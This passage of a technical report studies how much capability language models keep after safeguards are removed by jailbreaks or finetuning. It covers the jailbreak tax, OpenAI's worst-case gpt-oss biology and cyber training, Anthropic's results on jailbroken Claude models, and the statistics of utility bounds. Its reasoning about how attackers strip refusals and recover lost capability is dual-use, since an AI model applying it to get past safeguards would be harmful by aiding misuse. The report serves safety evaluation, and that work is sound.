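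| TroubleshootingBench | 156, on 52 unpublished lab procedures | short text | 36.4% at the 80th percentile |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | multiple choice | 63% at the 80th percentile; 80% by consensus |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), text only | 101, on problems in virology experiments | all the correct options | about 22% on average, on the full test with images |

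ProtocolQA is a multiple-choice test in LAB-Bench. OpenAI (2025) explains in the gpt-oss model card that it removed the answer options to make the test harder and more realistic. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that scientists had used themselves and that were not online, so that a model could not have memorized or looked up the answers.

Whether a model is "better than experts" can depend on which expert score a study chooses. On the tacit-knowledge test, every model in OpenAI's comparison beat the 80th-percentile expert, but none beat the combined score of the experts' most common answers. Human scores also differ between versions of a test. The model card gives an average human score of 40% for an older virology test with 350 questions, while Wallace and colleagues give 22% for its successor. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model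 from November 2026, reports 52% on text-only virology troubleshooting, compared with 21.1% for human experts.

These tests can show large differences, but they have too few questions to reliably detect a loss of several points in practical skill after an attack. OpenAI compared models with experts on 52 of the TroubleshootingBench questions, one for each procedure. A score of 36% on 52 questions has a margin of error of about ±13 points, and a score of 50% on the 101 VCT questions has a margin of about ±10 points.

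A model's capacity for harm also depends on the information it can access. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data lacked dangerous knowledge, but could still use it when it appeared in the prompt, as it might after a web search. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining data filtering with other defences. A utility study should give the tampered model the tools an attacker would give it, because a test without search can understate what the model could help someone do.

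### Breaking refusals on questions with known answers

Even a close proxy test doesn't show how well a tampered model performs on questions it used to refuse, because the original model also answers most of the test's questions. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) solved this in *The Jailbreak Tax* by making models refuse harmless questions.

The researchers recorded a model's accuracy on biology or mathematics questions, made it refuse the subject, then attacked the refusal and graded the resulting answers. Because each question has a known answer, they could grade the responses without judging whether a harmful answer would work. They could also compare the attacked model's accuracy with its accuracy before it was made to refuse, so they knew how well it could have done.

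The refusals in Meta's Llama 3.1 models came from either an instruction or finetuning. The 70-billion-parameter version refused 99.6% of GSM8K problems when instructed to and 95.5% after finetuning. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals came from Anthropic's own safety training. It refused 92.8% of mathematics problems that had been reworded to mention harmful subjects, even though the calculations were the same. Other versions, about harmless but unusual subjects such as mythical creatures, tested whether strange wording alone caused mistakes.

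The jailbreak tax is the relative drop in accuracy:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy on answered questions}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The measure doesn't count refusals as wrong answers, so it separates what the model can do from how often the attack works. Across eight attacks, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. In one set-up, Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of GSM8K problems before the refusal training. Under the most damaging prompt attack, only about 8% of the answers it gave were right, a relative drop of 91%.

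An attack's success rate did not predict how much it reduced accuracy. Two attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the reworded problems, yet the attacks in that test reduced accuracy by as much as 26%.

But leaving out refused questions can bias the tax. Suppose a model gets 80% of all questions right, and an attack obtains answers only to the easier half, on which the original model would have scored 95%. If the attacked model scores 80% on that half, the formula gives a tax of zero, although the model has lost 15 points on the questions it answered. Some of the prompt attacks worked on fewer than half the questions, so this bias could have affected their results. It matters less for finetuning attacks that remove nearly all refusals. Comparing both models on only the questions the attacked model answered would avoid the problem.

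Finetuning, one of the eight attacks, largely preserved accuracy in both biology and mathematics. This is good evidence that getting past a model's refusals doesn't inherently damage its ability to answer. Most of the prompt attacks reduced accuracy more, although one kind of prompt attack and a simple counter-instruction also preserved it.

The finetuning result is less representative of real attacks than it looks. Nikolić and colleagues finetuned the model on correct answers in the same subject they tested, which could have repaired damage or taught the model something while removing the refusals. An attack that finetunes a model on harmful requests may use wrong answers and include no mathematics. The refusals were also new and narrow, whereas a developer's safety training covers many subjects and may be harder to separate from the rest of the model.

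A fairer test would keep the tested subject out of the attack's training data. A researcher could train a model to refuse mathematics questions as well as harmful requests, remove the refusals with data that contains no mathematics, and then measure the model's accuracy on mathematics. The attack could not inflate the score by giving the model practice in the subject. A low score on questions the model answered would show that the attack had weakened it, while continued refusal would show only that the attack had not generalized to mathematics.

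Nikolić and colleagues also checked whether the refusal training had made the models worse. On 1,425 MMLU questions in the humanities and social sciences, Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.6% before it was finetuned to refuse mathematics and 84.6% after. A model taught to refuse biology also showed no significant loss on a mathematics test. The largest losses in accuracy therefore came from the attacks, not the refusal training.

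### OpenAI's worst-case versions of gpt-oss

The original model is a poor baseline for genuinely harmful questions because it refuses to answer them. A developer can avoid this problem by using a helpful-only model, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to such models for this purpose.

OpenAI's helpful-only version refused almost nothing and kept its capability on GPQA after only mild tuning of the training settings. Wallace and colleagues also trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing, so the study estimates what a well-funded group could achieve rather than what a typical finetuning attack does.

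Biology scores rose substantially on many tests. Part of the increase was simply an end to refusals. On a set of long-answer questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused, and the trained version passed the approximate expert score of 20%. To find out how much of such a rise reflects greater skill, a researcher needs the helpful-only version as an intermediate step:

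$$\underbrace{D - R}_{\text{total rise}} = \underbrace{(H - R)}_{\text{fewer refusals}} + \underbrace{(D - H)}_{\text{extra training and tools}}$$

$R$, $H$ and $D$ are the scores of the released, helpful-only and domain-trained models. If these scores were 0%, 20% and 25%, only 5 of the 25 points would reflect new skill or better use of tools. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to fewer refusals and to web browsing.

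Even so, finetuning can raise a dangerous skill without moving a general benchmark, and the benchmark then understates the risk. Wallace and colleagues expected finetuning to improve gpt-oss in the risky subject but change its general ability little, since it had already had extensive general training. A broad test would barely show such a gain. For example, virology is one of 57 subjects in MMLU. On a version with ten questions per subject, a model that went from five right answers in virology to nine would gain only 0.7 points overall, well within the ±3.3 margin of error.

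A general benchmark can also stop being a fair test if its questions enter the training data. The biology training for gpt-oss included GPQA's biology questions and WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. High scores on those questions could reflect memorization, so Wallace and colleagues evaluated the model on other tests. Anyone auditing a tampered model found online has the same problem but doesn't know what the model was trained on, which is a good reason to include some unpublished questions.

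The domain-trained model still had clear weaknesses. It stayed below expert level at finding errors in laboratory procedures, despite extra training data aimed at that skill. Compared with a helpful-only version of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, it was one point better on tacit knowledge and worse on the other three in-house biology tests. (The model card ranks o3 first on tacit knowledge as well, but it reports on the release version of gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues tested a slightly earlier one.)

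The comparison with other open-weight models was closer. The trained gpt-oss was about equal to Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, and within the margin of error of R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking on the long-answer questions. It was significantly better than all three on TroubleshootingBench, but so was gpt-oss before the extra training. In four more tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, the trained model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1 with browsing and about the same as o3.

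Wallace and colleagues did not finetune the rival open models or give them the browsing tools that gpt-oss had, although they included Perplexity's research assistant as an estimate of what R1 could do with search. On the long-answer questions, they used jailbreak prompts to get past the rivals' refusals. Those prompts may have made the rivals' answers worse, an effect called the jailbreak tax, which did not apply to gpt-oss.

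Cybersecurity training achieved much less. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Training raised its score on professional-level hacking puzzles by less than the margin of error. Every model, including the original, scored 0% on exercises in simulated computer networks when given no hints, so those exercises could not show a loss of capability. A saturated test can also hide a loss.

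Most of the failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time, using tools and following instructions. Losses on general agentic tests, which require a model to work through many steps with tools, could therefore matter more in this field than losses on questions about computer security. These results are for a model from August 2025, and a stronger model might not have the same weaknesses.

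Before publication, outside reviewers questioned parts of the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including a request for a test of laboratory procedures that could not have leaked into the training data. The reviewers also recommended that OpenAI stop using ProtocolQA in its risk thresholds because the test covers real-world troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI rejected this recommendation, saying that removing the test would leave a major gap.

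That disagreement reflects a limit of all these tests. A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The tests measure the model's answers, but none of them measures how much those answers would help a novice.

### Prompt attacks on stronger models

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026), a study from Anthropic, tests how the jailbreak tax has changed as models have improved. The study applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured accuracy on five science tests. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had been attacking deployed safeguards.

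Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average under the jailbreaks, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at full effort. The table gives each model's accuracy without a jailbreak and its average accuracy under the jailbreaks. The relative drops are calculated from these scores. The last column shows the gain from letting a model reason before it answers, averaged over the models. Zhu and colleagues use this gain to measure how much reasoning a test requires.

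| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Relative drop | Opus 4.6, full effort | Relative drop | Gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2.3% | 1.1 |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0.0% | 6.8 |
| VCT, text only | 47.9% → 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6.3% | 7.5 |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 24.5% | 17.2 |
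| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 5.5% | 24.7 |

Opus 4.6's average drop depends heavily on CloningScenarios, a LAB-Bench test about planning the copying of DNA. Without that test, the drop would be about 3.5%. The test's scores are all multiples of 1/33, which suggests that it has only 33 questions, so the one large loss is the least certain.

The models lost more accuracy on tests that need reasoning. Averaged over all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond but by 12.0% on WMDP-Bio, which mostly requires recall. The pattern was strong in the three most capable models, but Haiku 4.5 lost about as much on recall as on reasoning. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive because there were only five tests, which differ in more than how much reasoning they require.

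In a preliminary experiment, jailbreaks caused larger losses on longer tasks. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 worked as a research agent on 30 biology tasks, searching for information and delegating parts of the work. Its average score was 58.6% without a jailbreak, and nine jailbreaks lowered it by an average of 40%. On the single-question tests, the relative loss for Opus 4.6 was 8 to 15%. Zhu and colleagues had to adapt jailbreaks designed for single questions, and they caution that a more skilled attacker might preserve more capability. At least one of the large losses came from an attack that interfered with the task instructions, so the 40% figure does not measure only lost ability.

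The study appears to contradict Nikolić and colleagues, who found that larger models fared no better under attack. But they compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, while Zhu and colleagues compared models that also differed in generation and reasoning ability. The attacks also differed. Many of Anthropic's jailbreaks disguised the request, and weaker models often failed to decipher it. A more capable model can decipher such a request, but it can't recover information that an attack has removed from a question, as some of the earlier attacks may have done.

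Zhu and colleagues used harmless questions to measure how much each jailbreak reduced a model's accuracy, and they assume the losses would be similar on harmful requests. Most of the jailbreaks could not get past Anthropic's safeguards, but the strongest one did, and Opus 4.6 at full effort lost only 2% of its accuracy under it. They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

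### From jailbreaks to finetuning

The size of the jailbreak tax can't be used to estimate how much performance a model loses from finetuning. A jailbreak doesn't change the weights, and the loss comes from what it adds to the prompt. In Anthropic's data, jailbreaks that added more text generally caused larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.69. A tampered model can usually answer a plain request, so it avoids that loss, but any damage to its weights remains during harmless tasks. An attack that finetunes a model to respond to a particular jailbreak could cause both kinds of loss.

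Stronger models also won't necessarily lose less when someone finetunes them. Stronger Claude models did better partly because they could understand disguised requests, an ability that gives no obvious protection against a harmful change to their weights. The open-weight results showed no consistent trend with size or generation.

Finetuning can also add knowledge or skill to a model, as the biology training for gpt-oss was meant to do. The jailbreak tax is measured against the original model's accuracy, which a finetuned model can exceed. A study should therefore report gains in the dangerous subject as well as losses, without averaging them together.

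Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of prompting each model and used the best score for each combination of jailbreak and test. No prompting method was best more than about a fifth of the time, and the best one changed with the model. This approach is worth copying because a tampered model may likewise need different prompting from the original, and researchers who use one fixed prompt could mistake a change in how the model responds to prompts for lost ability. Taking the best of ten scores favours lucky results, especially on a test with 33 questions, so researchers should use a separate set of questions to choose the prompt.

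The larger losses on reasoning have a parallel in finetuned models, whose mathematics scores often fall more than their factual recall. The causes probably differ, but a tampered model that still recalls hazardous facts may have become worse at planning with them, and single questions can't show whether it has. The 40% loss on agentic tasks came from jailbreaks, so it isn't an estimate of the loss from finetuning, but it is a strong reason to test tampered models on long tasks with tools before concluding that they are as capable as the originals.

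## When can a small drop be ignored?

Attacked models often score a few points below the originals, and researchers tend to treat such drops as negligible. Four arguments could justify this. The drop may be within measurement error, or no larger than benign finetuning would cause. It may be smaller than the model's lead over the attacker's next-best model. Or a patient attacker might be able to shrink it by trying other training settings. Each argument works for some purposes, but none shows that the tampered model has lost no capability.

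### Measurement error and ordinary damage

A researcher who ignores every drop within the margin of error will ignore larger drops on less precise benchmarks. Only a non-inferiority test can show that a loss is small.

Several small drops can also be significant together when none is significant alone. If a tampered model loses 2 points on each of five benchmarks, each with a margin of error of ±3.5 points, no single loss is significant. But if the errors are independent, the average loss is 2 points with a margin of ±1.6, which is unlikely to be chance. It is therefore worth looking at all the results together before dismissing any of them.

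Comparing a drop with a benign-finetuning baseline helps to explain it, but a drop no larger than the baseline's can still be severe. Benign finetuning alone has lowered one model's score by 33 points.

### The lead over the next-best model

An attacker who wants the most capable model available will accept some loss of capability in the best model if it still outperforms the alternatives. The gap between two current open-weight models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, shows how large that lead can be. Amazon (2026) published scores for both when it released Ergo's weights on 1 December.

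| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Kimi's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 3.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software workflows) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 3.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 35.7 | 21.3 | 14.4 |
| FMR-Bench (Amazon's private tasks) | 58.6 | 65.4 | −6.8 |

If an attack lowered Kimi's scores by 5 points on every test, Kimi would fall behind Ergo on the first two but stay well ahead on Terminal-Bench Science. It was already behind on Amazon's private tasks. Judging whether the drop matters therefore requires a test close to what the attacker wants to do. A general lead also may not extend to the dangerous subject. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights.

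Ergo's safeguards would also have to go, and removing them has its own cost. Let $g$ be the leader's lead before any attack, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ the utility costs of attacking the leader and the runner-up. The attacker picks whichever tampered model is better, so the most capability they lose, compared with an undamaged leader, is

$$\min(c_1,\; g + c_2)$$

The leader's release gives the attacker an advantage over what they could already do of

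$$\max(0,\; g - c_1 + c_2)$$

Kimi leads Ergo by 3.7 points on DeepSWE. If an attack lowers Kimi's score by 2 points and Ergo's score doesn't drop when it is attacked, the lead shrinks to 1.7 points, less than half its original size. If attacking Ergo also lowers its score by 2 points, the lead stays at 3.7. A developer who argues that a release adds little to existing risk therefore needs attack results for both models.

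One model's lead over another is also measured less carefully than a utility cost should be. The model card for an earlier version, *Kimi K3*, reports Kimi's DeepSWE score with Moonshot's own agent software but takes GLM-5.2's score from GLM's published results. A few points of such a lead could come from differences in how the models were tested.

The runner-up also depends on the attacker's hardware. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, noted in July that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, significantly more than other open-weight models. The company scored GLM-5.2 at 51 and DeepSeek v4 Pro at 44 on its index. An attacker who couldn't run Kimi K3 would have faced the 7-point gap between those two models instead.

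### What a patient attacker can recover

The evidence for this argument is good. OpenAI needed only mild tuning to remove gpt-oss's refusals while keeping its GPQA score, and for every model, the searches in TamperBench found attacks that stayed within the utility bound.

An attacker can recover much of a small drop by trying several training settings and keeping the best copy. Suppose ten copies trained with different settings have truly lost 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the attacker keeps the copy that scores best on a test with a standard error of 1.9 points. If both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution, the chosen copy will on average have truly lost about 1.8 points, so the search removes over half of the loss. The attacker will think it has removed all of it, because selection also favours copies that scored well by chance, and the chosen copy's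 measured score will show a slight gain.

Some of the loss may be unavoidable, though. Hossain and colleagues found more harm when they loosened their bound, which suggests that the last refusals can't be removed from some models without some loss of utility. An attacker using a commercial finetuning service also has few settings to change to reduce the loss.

The argument is about what an attacker could achieve, so it is a reason not to rely on a drop for protection. It doesn't reduce the drop in an existing copy, so a person who downloads someone else's "uncensored" model still gets whatever damage its maker left in it.

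### What an average can hide

A small average loss may hide a large loss in one subject. If a model scores 45% in each of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects and an attack reduces it to guessing in one, its accuracy in that subject falls by 35 points, but its average falls by only 2.5 points and the attacked model would pass TamperBench's bound. Similarly, a 30-point loss in one of MGSM's ten translated languages lowers their average by 3 points.

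Reporting each subject separately can reveal a collapse in one of them, but the samples are too small to detect modest losses reliably. If TamperBench's 560 questions were spread evenly over the 14 subjects, each would have 40. A drop from 18 right answers to four would be obvious, but a 10-point loss would be only four questions and could easily be chance. Checking 14 subjects also creates about a 50% probability that at least one shows a "significant" change when nothing has happened. It is better to name the one or two subjects that matter before testing and give them more questions.

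An average score that hides a lost ability is often less worrying for safety than one that drops while dangerous abilities remain. A model that has forgotten some law and history but kept its knowledge of chemistry will have a lower average, but that loss offers no protection against chemical misuse.

### Small error rates over long tasks

The compounding of errors that makes multi-step mathematics sensitive to damage is far stronger on tasks of 100 steps or more. Sinha, Arun and colleagues turned the relationship around, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), to ask how long a task a model can manage. If errors are again independent and never corrected, and each step succeeds with probability $p$, the length at which the model's success rate falls to $s$ is

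$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

The last column below gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.8% | 82% | 346 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 98% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 90% | under 0.01% | 6.6 steps |
| 89% | under 0.01% | 5.9 steps |

If a model's per-step accuracy falls from 99% to 98%, its error rate doubles and the length of task it can complete halves. The same 1-point drop from 90% shortens that length by only about 10%. From 99.9%, a drop of 0.1 points is enough to halve it. That is one extra mistake in 1,000 steps, which no benchmark in common use would detect.

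This is the best reason not to ignore a small drop, but the formula's assumptions are strong, and real models depart from them in both directions.

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that maps common words to numbers. At each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, yet even the best in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The error rate rose as the task went on, so the formula overestimated performance.

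The rise in errors came partly from the length of the text and partly from the models' own earlier mistakes. When researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, models made more errors later. An attack that slightly raises the error rate could therefore cause further errors.

Models that reason before they answer were largely unaffected. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps in a single turn, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, completed over 100. For a tampered model, no longer reasoning before it answers may therefore matter far more than losing a point of accuracy per step.

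Other results show a slower decline than the formula predicts. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) tests models that operate phone apps. GPT-5 completed 43.6% of tasks needing up to five steps, 31.4% of those needing six to ten, and 14.1% of longer ones. If length were the only cause of failure, roughly doubling the number of steps should have squared the success rate, reducing it from 43.6% to about 19% instead of 31.4%. GPT-5 must have failed many of the short tasks for reasons unrelated to length.

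A different model did best at each of the three task lengths, so comparing two models, or two tampered copies, on short tasks may not predict which does better on long ones.

The software around the model also matters. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's score on one kind of task fell to about a fifth of its short-task level by 13 steps. Its score declined much less when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. An attacker might recover some lost reliability with better tools.

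Attackers can also try again. At 37% success per attempt, six independent attempts give a better than 90% chance of at least one success. At 13%, it takes 17 attempts. The damage then roughly triples the attacker's computing bill but doesn't stop them, provided they can recognize a success. That is easy when the output is a program that either runs or doesn't, and much harder when it is advice about a laboratory procedure. Wallace and colleagues found that taking the most common of many gpt-oss answers did not improve scores on two sets of biology questions.

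It is also unclear what counts as a step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run with 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the system, and notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. A tampered model may finish as many tasks as the original but take far longer, so a utility study should record the number of actions along with the success rate.

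Researchers can't convert an MMLU-Pro score into a success rate on long tasks, so they need to test the model on long tasks directly. A model that falls from 45% to 43% on hard exam questions may be just as reliable as before at the easy steps that make up most of a long task, or noticeably less reliable.

### Skills near a threshold

Some tasks require a minimum level of skill, and a small drop could take a model below it. Developers' safety policies also set capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's "High" level for biology, and an attack might lower a model from just above a threshold to below it.

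Nobody knows which benchmark score marks the threshold. The tests of laboratory skill that OpenAI used have margins of error of 10 points or more, so they can't show that an attack that lowers a model's score by 2 points has moved it across the threshold. The threshold also depends on the attacker, since someone who already knows the subject needs less from the model than a novice does. Across many attackers and tasks, a small loss of skill should prevent only a few successes. Unless there is direct evidence to the contrary, it is safest to assume that the attacked model is on the same side of the threshold as the original.

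### Fixed utility bounds

A utility bound replaces these arguments with a fixed limit on the drop. Hossain and colleagues set theirs at a 10% relative drop on MMLU-Pro. They present it as a practical guard against attacks that merely overfit the harmfulness score, and accept that it may not be a general requirement for success. The bound works for that purpose because it excludes copies like the Qwen3-8B that lost 41 points.

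The test is much less reliable for copies near the limit. For a model that starts at 45%, the limit of 4.5 points is about the same size as the ±4.1-point margin of error for a single score on 560 questions. Even with a question-by-question comparison, a copy with a true loss of 3 points would fail about one time in five, and a copy with a true loss of 6 points would pass about as often. A copy with a true loss of exactly 4.5 points would be equally likely to pass or fail.

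Errors in the original model's score make this worse because they affect every comparison. If the original scored too high by chance on those 560 questions, all 40 copies in a search will seem to have lost more than they did.

Reporting each copy as inside the 4.5-point bound, outside it, or undecided would be more honest than using only the first two verdicts. On 560 questions, a measured loss below about 1.4 points puts a copy inside the bound with reasonable confidence, a loss above 7.6 points puts it outside, and anything between is undecided. Running the undecided copies on all of the roughly 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions would narrow the undecided range to between 3.8 and 5.2 points, and only a fraction of the copies would need this longer test.

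A relative bound is stricter for weak models, and for strong ones it can become very lenient.

| Original score | Largest drop allowed (points) | Increase in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1.8 | 2% |
| 45% | 4.5 | 8% |
| 85% | 8.5 | 57% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 190% |

A model that gets 95% right could make almost three times as many mistakes and still count as intact. If each answer were a step in a longer task, the longest task the model could complete half the time would fall from 13.5 steps to 4.4. For strong models it makes more sense to limit the rise in the error rate, or to switch to a harder test.

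### Multiplying safety by capability

Another approach has no bound at all and combines safety and capability in one score. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, finetuned eleven small open-weight models on biology data for 500 steps and tested them every 100. Their safety measure is one minus the accuracy on WMDP-Bio. Capability is the average accuracy on MMLU, ARC (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). They multiply the two at each step $t$ and integrate over the run. The scores they report correspond to dividing by its length, $T$:

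$$\mathrm{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \text{safety}(t) \times \text{capability}(t)\, dt$$

A higher tamper resistance integral (TRI) is meant to indicate a more resistant model. The product suits a developer who wants a model that is both safe and useful, because a defence can't get a high score by ruining the model. But it is a poor measure of what an attacker gets. The invented models below keep the same scores throughout the run.

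| Model | WMDP-Bio accuracy | Safety | Capability | TRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe but useless | 10% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Capable but unsafe | 70% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Guesses every answer (four options) | 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The first two models tie, although only the second is any use to an attacker. The third knows nothing and narrowly beats both.

The real data include a case close to the first row. Llama-3-8B-Instruct defended with TAR had an average safety of 0.917 and an average capability of 0.144, and ranked last of the eleven. (Its TRI is 0.145 in the ranking but 0.161 in the text.) A safety of 0.917 means about 8% accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where guessing would give 25%, so lack of knowledge alone can't explain the score. The model was probably failing to give valid answers, as it often did in TamperBench, and each failure raises the safety score.

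Dahlgren and Muhamed let users weight safety and capability by raising them to different powers. This breaks the tie, but the choice of weights determines which model scores higher. Squaring safety gives the useless model 0.16 and the unsafe one 0.05. Squaring capability instead gives them 0.04 and 0.11, so the model that would help an attacker looks more resistant.

The score also favours models with middling accuracy. A model with the same accuracy $a$ on hazardous and general questions scores $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%.

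Small differences in the ranking mean little. Llama-3-8B-Instruct defended with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, while the undefended comparison, a slightly different model called Llama 3.1, scored 0.316. Changing the batch size moved Llama 3.1's score by 0.022, much more than that 0.005 gap. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, the same ones at every checkpoint, so averaging over the run doesn't remove the error from the choice of questions.

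Testing throughout the run is more useful than testing only at the end. A defence that holds for 400 steps is better than one that fails after 50, and a single final test would miss the difference. Dahlgren and Muhamed also found that the decline was uneven, with temporary recoveries. An attacker can stop at any point, so the best checkpoint for the attacker matters more than the average. A plot of harmfulness against capability for every checkpoint would show that best checkpoint and place the first two models in the table far apart.

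### Tolerances for developers, researchers and auditors

A developer deciding whether to release a model should not count a small drop as protection. Zhu and colleagues give the same advice about jailbreaks to developers writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. In their tests, jailbroken Opus 4.6 at full effort still did better, on average, than an older model, Sonnet 4.5, that was not jailbroken. The advice applies at least as well to finetuning, because an attacker with the weights can search for better settings and teach the model new skills.

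Even a real loss may amount to only a few months of progress. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index on 3 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that a public proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo scored 323, a level first reached 177 days earlier. An attack that lowered Kimi's score by 14 points, or about 4%, would put it another 84 days behind the frontier. The conversion is rough because the frontier advances in jumps, so a loss of a few points might not change the lag at all.

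A developer could reasonably give some weight to a large drop in utility, but only if the drop persisted after a search for attacks that also preserve utility.

To claim that an attack causes no loss of utility, a researcher needs a non-inferiority test with the largest acceptable loss fixed in advance. The test must cover at least one benchmark of multi-step reasoning and one of recall, preferably on several tampered copies of the model. The acceptable loss should depend on the use in question. For example, a limit of 5 points is too loose to show that a tampered Kimi would keep its lead over Ergo in software engineering, because that lead is only 3.7 points. A study that can't meet this standard can still report the largest loss consistent with its data.

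An auditor can't infer from normal scores that a model is untampered, because many attacks leave scores nearly unchanged. Suppose 30% of the models in a collection are tampered, and that 90% of those have normal scores, compared with 95% of the rest. Among models with normal scores, 29% are tampered, which is almost the same as the 30% in the whole collection. A low score is also weak evidence of tampering, since harmless finetuning can cause it.

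Testing the model on harmful requests is more informative, but the auditor has to test the original as well. Mistral-7B-Instruct had a StrongREJECT score of 0.64 before Hossain and colleagues attacked it, so a high harmfulness score alone doesn't prove tampering. If the original's weights are public, the auditor can compare the two sets of weights to see whether anyone has changed them, then use the refusal tests to see what the change did.
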